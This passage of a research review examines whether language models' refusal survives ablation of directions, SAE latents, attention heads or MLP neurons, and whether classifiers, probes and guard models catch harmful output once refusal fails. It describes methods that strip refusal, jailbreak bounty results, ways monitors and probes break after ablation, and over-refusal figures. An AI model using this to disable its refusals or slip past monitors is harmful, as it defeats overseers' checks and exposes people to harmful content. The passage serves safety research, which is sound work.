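where b and γ are constants for that unit. A unit that switches on only when the signal is lost would stay flat and then jump. Instead, straight lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two values in between fairly well. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative, meaning that the unit worked against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small's name-copying task. Seven followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

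A unit whose response follows a straight line doesn't switch on suddenly, but it can still be a backup. With b = 0 and γ = −1.4, a unit's contribution rises from −1.4 to 0 when the signal disappears (the second row of the table). With b = 1.4 and γ = −1.4, it rises from 0 to 1.4 (the first row). Ahmad and colleagues report that some units opposed the verdict in the intact model while others had little effect on it. If a unit that had little effect supports the verdict after an ablation, it is replacing lost support, even if it responds in proportion to the loss.

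Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues mostly swapped a neuron's value for its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They also studied one task at a single token, and chose units whose outputs visibly favour or suppress words related to truth.

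Rushing and Nanda suggest why real backups might exist. Perhaps many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one that detects that it is needed does it and outputs a signal that it is done. If that head is removed, the job still needs doing, so a later head does it. GPT-2 Small's backup name movers fit this explanation because they copy names in other kinds of text. They also copied names when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

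### Silent latents and refusal

None of these experiments concerned refusal or safety-specific attention heads. The closest evidence comes from Prakash and colleagues, who zeroed SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, choosing a separate set for each of 861 harmful prompts.

When they checked whether these latents had been active in the first place, many had not. In Llama, 77 of the 110 latents were silent on prompts for which the experimenters had zeroed them, and in Gemma 1,656 of 2,538 were. Leaving the silent ones out of the ablation should have made no difference, since they were already at zero. In fact the number of prompts on which the ablation stopped refusal fell sharply:

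| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Active and silent latents zeroed | about 600 (70%) | about 280 (33%) |
| Only active latents zeroed | 372 (43%) | 103 (12%) |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that removing the active latents caused the silent ones to switch on and compensate, as in the Hydra effect. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen active latents. This stopped refusal on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama, so the number of latents removed doesn't explain the main result. The control doesn't test the silent latents, because the random sets contained only active ones.

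Some of the cases may have another explanation. Prakash and colleagues checked for activity on the prompt, but a latent that is inactive there may become active while the model writes its response. If the ablation also covered the response, such a latent could affect the result without compensating for anything.

One step in their follow-up makes this harder to dismiss. They describe zeroing only the silent latents and discarding the prompts on which this had no effect. Zeroing latents that were silent throughout should never have an effect, so either the description is imprecise or some of the latents were active later.

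The follow-up did find changes on the prompt. After the researchers zeroed the active latents in Llama, 74% of the silent ones became active on what they call system tokens, which mark the structure of a conversation and aren't part of the user's request.

### Activity on the begin-of-text token

About 97% of those reactivated latents in Llama fired on the token that marks the start of every text. This is an odd place for a backup to refusal, because a latent that becomes active there can't have detected that the request is harmful. Each position in a transformer receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and nothing comes before this token. Its activations in the intact model are therefore the same for harmful and harmless requests, and zeroing a given set of latents changes them in the same way for both.

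A change at the first position could still affect the response, because later positions rely heavily on that position. The internal vectors at the starting token are drastically different from those of ordinary tokens, as *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes, and attention heads use them to add a term to their output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls this term an implicit bias and reports that it is almost identical across positions and inputs. In the experiments in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), weakening the concentration of attention on the starting token could help a model, but removing it completely made performance worse.

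The reactivation might therefore be a side effect of disturbing an unusual vector. At a position with extreme values, even a small relative change could push several latents over their activation thresholds. Zeroing those latents too would further change the vector and the constant bias it supplies to the rest of the text. Refusal might then fail because this bias is abnormal, not because the model has lost a backup.

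Llama's performance on ordinary text supports the same conclusion. Zeroing the selected latents raised its loss on a general collection of documents from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. An increase of 0.89 means the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token fell by more than half. In Gemma, the loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55.

Gemma's silent latents also behaved differently. They became active on many kinds of token, and the begin-of-text token accounted for only 16% of the activity. Prakash and colleagues then asked harmless questions while clamping the latents that had fired on this token to positive values at that position. At a low setting, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At a higher setting, it said meditation was illegal and that it would not answer. In Llama, similar clamping mostly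 produced repetitive text with a few uses of "no".

The case for a true backup is stronger in Gemma, where clamping the latents can push the model towards refusing. But clamping only shows what a latent can do at a chosen strength, which may differ from what it does after an ablation, and the researchers report no comparison with other latents clamped on the same token. Reactivation is clearest in Llama, but there it seems at least as likely to be a disturbance as a backup.

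Prakash and colleagues also identified other latents connected with refusal and zeroed only those. In Llama, this stopped refusal on 330 of the 372 prompts for which zeroing active latents had been enough. It also switched off 12% of the original active latents and cut the activity of the rest by 81% on average, so the two groups seem to belong to one chain. In Gemma, it worked on only eight prompts and hardly affected the original latents. They think refusal in Gemma may follow several paths at once, which would be a form of redundancy that doesn't require anything to switch on.

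A comparison from image recognition suggests how to separate these explanations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computes. In that vision model, compensation depended on the content of the block and not on the size of the change. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the latents in Llama and Gemma. Repeating the ablation while leaving the begin-of-text token alone would also help.

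### Limits on repair when a direction is removed

If later components could easily restore refusal, removing a refusal direction should fail more often than it does. When the direction is ablated at every layer, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, a later head or neuron could restore refusal only through some other direction.

But Siu and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at a single point, so later layers could write it back. In the four models they tested, those layers didn't restore enough of it to keep refusal working. Zeroing a few latents leaves much more of the original signal in place, so a little compensation may be enough to make the model refuse again.

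### Recovery in the middle of a response

Self-repair takes place while the model computes one token, but a model can also recover over the course of a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things and tried to push them off topic by adding the direction of an SAE latent for an unrelated subject at every token. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

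Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better about half the time, giving a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 responses. Only explicit restarts counted, so these figures would exclude cases where a model drifted back to the subject without comment.

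McKenzie and colleagues then looked for latents that distinguished on-topic answers from answers to a different question, and found 26. Zeroing these during steering reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random latents with similar activity did not reduce it, and the effect of zeroing the 26 persisted on new questions. But most of the repeated attempts remained, and only about half of the 26 latents were more active on off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a mechanism that monitors the model's output.

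Much of the effect comes from the model processing its own earlier output. When given the beginning of an off-topic answer, the unsteered model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. Its corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the steered model. Restarts can therefore be explained without an internal detector of steering.

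It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In 447 cases of recovery, the steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement. For the rest, the wording of the correction may help more than ordinary text does, or other components may start to contribute.

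These results are about staying on topic, so applying them to refusal is an inference. After an ablation, a model might start to answer a harmful request and then refuse to continue once its partial answer is in the context. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, and an ablation applied at every token could remove the feature needed for that late refusal. Even if recovery were as common for refusal as in their experiment, a rate of 3.8% would explain very few of the prompts that Gemma still refused after Prakash and colleagues' ablation.

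## Can attention heads preserve refusal?

Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that move information between token positions, which makes them good candidates for preserving refusal when an ablation covers only part of the network. If information about harm survives at one position, a later head can copy it to the position where the response begins. Several experiments suggest that refusal depends on many heads, so a model can lose one and still refuse. There is much less evidence that heads restore refusal after an ablation removes the feature itself.

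### How information about harm reaches the response

A chat prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that close the user's message and open the model's turn. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so any information in their activations about a particular request must have come through attention heads.

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six chat models. When a request was harmful, some heads attended less to the request and more to the closing tokens of the prompt. The researchers then replaced activations from harmful prompts with activations from harmless ones, either at the request or at the closing tokens. Replacing them at the closing tokens made the models much more likely to comply than replacing them at the request did. Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend mostly on information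 that heads have already gathered at the closing tokens by the time a response begins.

Heads can also gather this information again later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the tokens that open the model's turn and inserting them again partway through a response. The activations at the inserted tokens made it easy to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and this became easier as the response grew longer.

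Suppose two attention heads, one in an early layer and one in a late layer, read information about harm at the last word of a request. Each adds 2 along the refusal direction at the final token of the prompt. Projecting out that direction at the final token, at a layer between the two heads, removes the early head's contribution. The late head still reads the information at the last word of the request and adds its 2.

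Projecting out the refusal direction at every position, but at only one layer, may not prevent refusal either. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 the harmfulness direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the projection would leave the harmfulness direction almost unchanged. A later head could turn it into a new refusal signal.

Removing the direction at every layer and position also erases whatever later heads write along it, so those heads can preserve refusal only if some other direction can lead to it.

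It is less clear whether models use the route, since Siu and colleagues' ablation at a single point still stopped most refusals. The experiments below removed attention heads, which shows how many heads refusal depends on. None of them removed a refusal feature at one position and then traced which heads restored it.

### One head or many?

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea that a single head might matter for refusal. In Llama 2 7B Chat, disabling one of the 1,024 heads, chosen separately for each request, raised the average rate of harmful compliance on three benchmarks from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, the rate rose from 27% to 55%.

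However, "disabling" a head meant making it attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it still produced an output, which was now an average over the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues also tried shrinking a head's output almost to zero, which is much closer to an ablation. The table shows the change in Llama 2's harmful compliance, in percentage points, on two benchmarks (Malicious Instruct, then JailbreakBench).

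| Heads chosen | Intervention | One head | Five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole dataset | Attention flattened | +63, +58 | +66, +63 |
| Once for the whole dataset | Output shrunk | +1, −1 | +3, 0 |
| Separately for each request | Attention flattened | +66, +62 | +56, +52 |
| Separately for each request | Output shrunk | +7, +3 | +28, +44 |

Shrinking one head's output did almost nothing, so the main result doesn't show that refusal depends on that head's output. Zhou and colleagues think flattened attention stops a head from identifying the harmful part of a request, and that redundancy elsewhere in the model can hide the loss of its output. Alternatively, the flattened head may disrupt later layers by sending them an average they rarely receive. Shrinking the outputs of five heads chosen for the particular request did weaken refusal considerably.

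### Removing up to 200 heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested larger sets of attention heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B. For each of 50 harmful requests, they ranked the heads by how much of their output lay along the refusal direction, then masked growing numbers of them. They used Llama Guard to classify the responses.

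Many of the same heads ranked near the top for different requests, and in Llama 2 a few did so for all 50 requests. Masking a moderate number of heads substantially raised the rate of harmful responses. With 40 heads masked, Llama 2 wrote a fake news report of an alien invasion that it had previously refused to write. With 50 masked, Llama 3 also answered a request it had refused. Fifty heads are about 5% of the total in these models, so refusal is concentrated in a small share of the heads, though in more than one or two. At around 200 masked heads, responses became very short or incoherent, so Huang and colleagues did not mask more.

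Qwen behaved oddly before it reached that point. It increasingly gave non-committal replies, often saying that it was sorry but wasn't sure what the user meant:

| Heads masked | Non-committal replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 0% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 150 | 36% |
| 200 | 46% |

In one example, Qwen refused to write a tutorial on hacking government databases. It began to write the tutorial with 50 or 100 heads masked, and asked for clarification with 150 or 200 masked. A search for "I'm sorry" would count the requests for clarification as refusals, so refusal would seem to disappear and then return.

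Huang and colleagues interpret these replies as uncertainty or incoherence rather than recovered safety. That seems likely, although the model repeated the phrase about hacking correctly, so it could still copy words from the request. They don't report results for harmless requests. If Qwen with 200 masked heads also failed to understand a question about baking, the harmfulness of the requests would not explain the replies.

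They also do not compare their chosen heads with the same number of random ones, so some of the loss of refusal could come from general damage to the model. Their ranking does not distinguish heads that promote refusal from heads that suppress it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads of the second kind in reasoning models, and ablating 3% of them cut the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%.

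### Training with randomly dropped heads

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to make refusal depend on more heads. They gave each model further safety training on 256 harmful instructions, paired with the model's own responses. During this training, they switched off each head at random with a probability of one half and doubled the output of the rest, which keeps the expected total the same. They left all heads on for harmless instructions. The combined training loss was

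0.2 × (loss on harmful instructions, heads dropped) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless instructions, all heads on)

If training drops each attention head independently half the time, a model with only one head that can trigger a refusal makes many mistakes. With ten such heads, all ten are missing only once in 1,024 times, so training favors redundancy.

After this training, harmful responses increased much more slowly as the researchers masked more heads. The models also resisted four automated jailbreak methods far better. Before training, at least one of these methods had succeeded on every request for each model. "Over-refusal" is the refusal rate on a deliberately difficult set of harmless prompts. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

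| Model | Success rate of the most effective jailbreak | Over-refusal | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 0.7% | 79.1% → 81.1% | 46.4% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 1.3% | 62.6% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 63.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2.0% | 54.3% → 54.2% | 54.2% → 53.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 13.3% | 69.9% → 70.0% |

These are large improvements with little downside, but part of the gain may come from the additional training examples rather than from dropping heads. Huang and colleagues compare each model only with its original version, not with one that received the same extra training with every head switched on.

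Spreading refusal over more heads may also do little to protect it from the removal of a direction, if all the heads write along that direction. Training a model to withstand that kind of ablation is a separate problem.

### Refusal circuits in MLP neurons

Heads can bring information about harm to the right position, but other components may have to turn it into a refusal. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for these components among MLP neurons. They define a refusal circuit as a small set of components that can express refusal by itself, and in each of three models they found one with less than 1% of the MLP neurons.

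Yu and colleagues ran the ablation on three models. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had been pretrained but not safety-trained. Such models already refuse some harmful requests. The third was an instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B. Yu and colleagues switched off the whole circuit and measured refusals on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, then repeated the test with the same number of random neurons switched off instead.

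| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.8% | 0.6% | 42.1% |

A rate of 0.6% is a single refusal. The experiment left every attention head intact, so the heads could not preserve refusal without these neurons. The comparison with random neurons is convincing for Llama and Mistral, but less so for Qwen, where removing random neurons also stopped most refusals and roughly doubled the rate of responses judged harmful. Yu and colleagues don't report whether the ablated models could still answer ordinary questions.

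When they instead kept only the circuit's MLP neurons, all three models refused every harmful request in a sample of 50. This evidence is limited because they report no matching test on harmless requests, and a model that has lost 99% of its MLP neurons might refuse any request.

Separate searches in the same model found different circuits, with an average overlap of 26%. Removing one circuit stops refusal even though others exist, because the circuits share many neurons. The 26% counts shared neurons as a fraction of all the neurons in either circuit. If two circuits are the same size, each contains about 41% of the other's neurons, so removing one also severely damages the other. The search also selected for sets whose removal led to compliance, so it would tend to find neurons that many routes share.

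*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports even smaller overlaps, of 3% to 6%, between the sets of neurons that two methods selected. Changing either set could add refusal to a model. This shows that there are many ways to add refusal, but not that a model which already refuses has a backup set in case it loses one.

Researchers have not settled how much of refusal comes from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights of a safety-trained Llama 2 with those of its pretrained version, and the model remained almost as safe, so safety training had apparently changed little in the heads that mattered for safety. But in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found only a weak precursor of the refusal direction in the pretrained version of OLMo-3 7B, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final direction. A pretrained model may be able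 to refuse and still acquire a largely new refusal direction later.

Yu and colleagues also tried limiting safety training to the neurons in a circuit. Averaged over four training runs, harmful compliance on HarmBench was 5.5% in Llama, compared with 20.3% when they trained a random set of neurons of the same size. The gains were smaller in the other two models. This is further evidence that the neurons matter, but the method concentrates the changes in less than 1% of the MLP neurons, which is the opposite of what head dropout does. Yu and colleagues don't test whether the resulting refusals are easier to remove.

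### Dispensable heads in an indispensable set

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that no single head was necessary for refusal in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the only model tested head by head. This finding contrasts with the evidence for critical heads and circuits.

This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 6. Removing any one head leaves 9, so a test of individual heads would find none that mattered. Removing five leaves 5, and the model no longer refuses. No head has to switch on or compensate for this to happen, although self-repair could further hide the importance of individual heads.

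Reblitz-Richardson's measurements in OLMo-3 look much like this example. The most important head supplied 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution to refusal at the end of the prompt. The top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 to reach 80%. MLP layers supplied 38% of the total signal written there. Whether a refusal survives the loss of ten such heads depends on how far above the threshold the signal started, which can vary between requests as well as between models.

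The locations of the heads also vary between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined a direction shared by refusals on safety grounds and refusals due to missing knowledge. The heads that contributed most to this direction were in late layers in Llama and Qwen models, but were spread more widely in Gemma. In all three models, ablating the top five heads weakened the signal along the direction more than ablating random heads did. The experiment did not measure whether the models stopped refusing.

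*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found the most influential refusal heads in lower layers, whereas Huang and colleagues found them mainly in middle and upper layers. The first study selected heads by where they attend, and the second by what they output. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from looking at different stages of one process, in which early heads detect signs of harm and later heads pass on the refusal signal.

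## Can filters catch harmful output after refusal has failed?

The backups described so far are all parts of the model. Many deployed models also have external filters, which can block a harmful response after the model has failed to refuse. If a filter is a separate network that reads text, an ablation inside the model leaves the filter intact. If it reads the model's activations, the same ablation may disable both the filter and refusal.

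### What each filter reads

| Filter | What it reads | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the response begins |
| Output filter | The response | While the model writes, or afterwards |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the response together | Before the response begins and while the model writes |
| Probe | The model's activations | At any token |

Chat services usually show text as the model writes it, so a filter that needed the complete response would either act too late or keep the user waiting. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an output filter to predict from a partial response whether the complete one will be harmful. If the filter's score passes a threshold at any token, the system stops the response, though the user has already seen the earlier part.

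An input classifier can act before the model answers, but it can't take the answer into account. An exchange classifier uses both the prompt and the response, which helps when a response looks harmless without its prompt.

Probes need by far the least computation of the four, because they use activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library in which a probe can end a response before the model produces its next token. If the probe takes too long, the operator's settings determine whether the response continues or stops.

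### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and responses for each category. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

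Of 405 people invited to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a domain. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave, but nine reached that level on more than six questions.

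A filter can detect harmful text and still fail to stop it. One report first seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but the output classifier had worked correctly. A programming error had allowed users to receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The human attackers never tried this version, so the result from their 3,000 hours of attacks applies only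 to the prototype.

Neither test directly shows how well the classifiers would work for a model that had lost its refusals. The closest evidence comes from a sample of the attackers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding an input classifier to the safety-trained model reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. Refusal training made little difference on these prompts, so ablating refusal might not have made much difference either.

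That would not hold for openly harmful requests. The attackers had reworded their questions to get past the safeguards, often so much that even a model without safety training gave little harmful detail. Refusal normally prevents most harmful responses to open requests, and after an ablation the filter would have to catch them all.

### Adding a probe

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could get a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering it among harmless material. They could also get the model to answer in coded language, which the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the prompt. Replacing the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier helped against both attacks, but the safeguards then needed 50% more compute.

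To make screening more efficient, the researchers arranged classifiers in stages. A classifier that needed little compute screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a stronger one. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because they led to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the system calculates

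final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Paid attackers tested each version. In the table, an attack counts as a success if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Compute, relative to the first system | Successful attacks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
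| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. One successful attack in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, higher than the 0.019 per thousand measured for the first system. The systems were also tested on different models, and the bounty rules changed between tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack on the final system that worked for all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found one that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools.

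Combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier could each catch some attacks that the other missed. But these measurements come from a model with intact activations.

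### Filters in use in late 2026

Probes are now in commercial use outside Anthropic. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), Google has deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues.

Anthropic has also added a check that uses the guarded model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a short instruction after each response that prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation and give it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, with false alarms at 1%, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It has been running since June and has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

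Self-assessment happens after the response, so it cannot stop that response, though it can lead to action against the user. It also uses the same weights that produced the response. An ablation that stopped a model from refusing might therefore change how the model judges its own conversations, though this is an inference from the design.

### How an ablation can disable a filter

A separate classifier gives the same text the same score whether or not someone has ablated the model that wrote it. More harmful responses may still get through after an ablation because the model produces more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intact model gives harmful responses to 2% of harmful requests and that the filter misses 5% of harmful responses. Then a harmful response reaches the user for 0.1% of harmful requests. If an ablation raises the 2% to 80% and the filter still misses 5%, the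 figure becomes 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%.

If the same ablation also raises the filter's miss rate from 5% to 50%, the figure becomes 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. This is a correlated failure, in which one disturbance weakens both safeguards. Measuring each safeguard separately on the intact model would not reveal it.

Adding a separate classifier that checks only the responses the probe flags does not necessarily help, because the classifier never receives the harmful responses the probe misses. If the probe misses half of the harmful responses and the classifier misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 52.5%. If 80% of requests produce harmful responses, 42% of requests lead to harmful responses that reach the user.

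*Before the Last Token* (2026) describes this problem in a staged system where a probe must flag a prompt before the second stage can make the model refuse. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly depends on its probe, which determines what gets escalated and supplies more than half of the final score.

How much an ablation disturbs a probe depends on the angle between the two directions. A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation h. After the researcher projects out a refusal direction r, the score at that point becomes

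w·h′ + b = w·h + b − (h·r)(w·r)

If w is perpendicular to r, the last term is zero and the score stays the same. If w points along r, every prompt gets the score b, so the probe can no longer tell prompts apart. Most cases will lie in between. Suppose w·r = 0.6, and h·r is 5 for a harmful prompt and −5 for a harmless one. If their scores were 4 and −4, the ablation changes them to 1 and −1. The harmful prompt still scores higher, but a probe with its threshold at 2 now misses it. Later layers also receive altered input, so a probe's score there could change by more or less than this formula gives.

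### Could a probe still detect harm?

Recognising harm is partly separate from refusing, so an ablated model may still represent a request as harmful. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides the most direct test, comparing two small Qwen models with versions that had their refusal directions removed. It used a detector that learned what activations on 200 harmless prompts normally look like and gave high scores to prompts whose activations deviated from that pattern.

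The detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It went from 0.950 before the ablation to 0.952 after it in one model, and from 0.942 to 0.937 in the other. The detector worked about as well after the models lost refusal as it had before.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar result in OLMo-3 7B. Ablating the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while a probe for moral content remained 100% accurate. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes fitted to an ablated version of Llama 3 8B distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones well enough to serve as a training signal.

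In all three cases, the researchers fitted the detector to the ablated model. In a real deployment, a probe's weights and threshold would usually have been fixed before the ablation. There is reason to expect such a probe to lose some accuracy, because *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that ablating refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the distance between its representations of safe and unsafe prompts by 37.8%.

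The best evidence on fixed probes comes from fine-tuning instead of ablation. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted probes to eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data were harmless, but in 84 versions compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

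In those 84 versions, the probe missed at most 3% of harmful requests when it read activations at the last token of the request, but a median of 39% when it read them at the last token before the response. The requests whose scores had fallen furthest at the second position tended to be the ones that the model now answered, so a probe there would fail most often on the requests for which it was needed.

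By analogy, a fixed probe at the end of the request might still work after refusal is ablated, while a probe just before the response would probably fail more often. Nobody has tested this directly, and the analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning left the activations at the request readable, whereas an ablation at every token changes those activations too. An intervention might also remove the representation of harm itself. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that ablating a harm direction in two models cut refusal from about 94% to about 60%. A probe that used the same direction would probably have failed.

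Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested probes at both positions in 15 models, using prompts that they had reworded or disguised. The results from probes at the end of the request depended little on whether the particular model refused, but these probes detected harm poorly. In every model, a classifier based only on word frequencies ranked prompts by harmfulness more accurately than Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' harm detector, which reads this position.

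Detection was better just before the response, where readings caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But these readings did better because they tracked the model's decision to refuse more closely, including refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed. This stronger signal is therefore more likely than the weaker one to disappear when refusal does.

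### Fixed thresholds

After a language model is updated, a probe can still rank prompts correctly but fail because its threshold is no longer in the right place. Shire and Kim measured this in 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with its updated version. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main tests. Most of the large shifts produced too many alarms, but one produced too few.

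Shire and Kim found that after ordinary model updates, resetting a probe's threshold using stored harmless prompts returned its false alarm rate to the target without any new labels. They did not test ablated models. The same method might work after an ablation, but only if the probe still scores harmful and harmless prompts differently enough to tell them apart.

A probe's reliability also depends on how the model is changed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, but often became unreliable after fine-tuning. Probes for private information degraded most, while those for refusal and compliance were comparatively stable.

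### Separate filters with shared blind spots

Two filters can fail together even if they share no components. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared monitors on requests with milder and blunter wording. Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, and caught more of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. In 15 of 21 pairs of monitors, both missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

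This makes filters less useful against disguised requests, which can get past both the model and the monitor. But it may be an advantage after an ablation, because many of the requests that the model newly answers will be blunt ones it used to refuse, and monitors catch those best. A separate filter's record against jailbreaks could therefore underestimate how well it would do with an ablated model, though nobody has measured this.

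### Guard models and refusal wording

Ablation often weakens refusal without removing it completely, so a response can contain both an apology and harmful instructions. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that such responses can mislead guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Adding a refusal phrase to a harmful response sometimes changed a guard model's classification to safe, even though all the harmful content remained.

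The likely cause is the training data. One widely used dataset contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. About half are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this dataset could learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, because the dataset contains no counterexamples.

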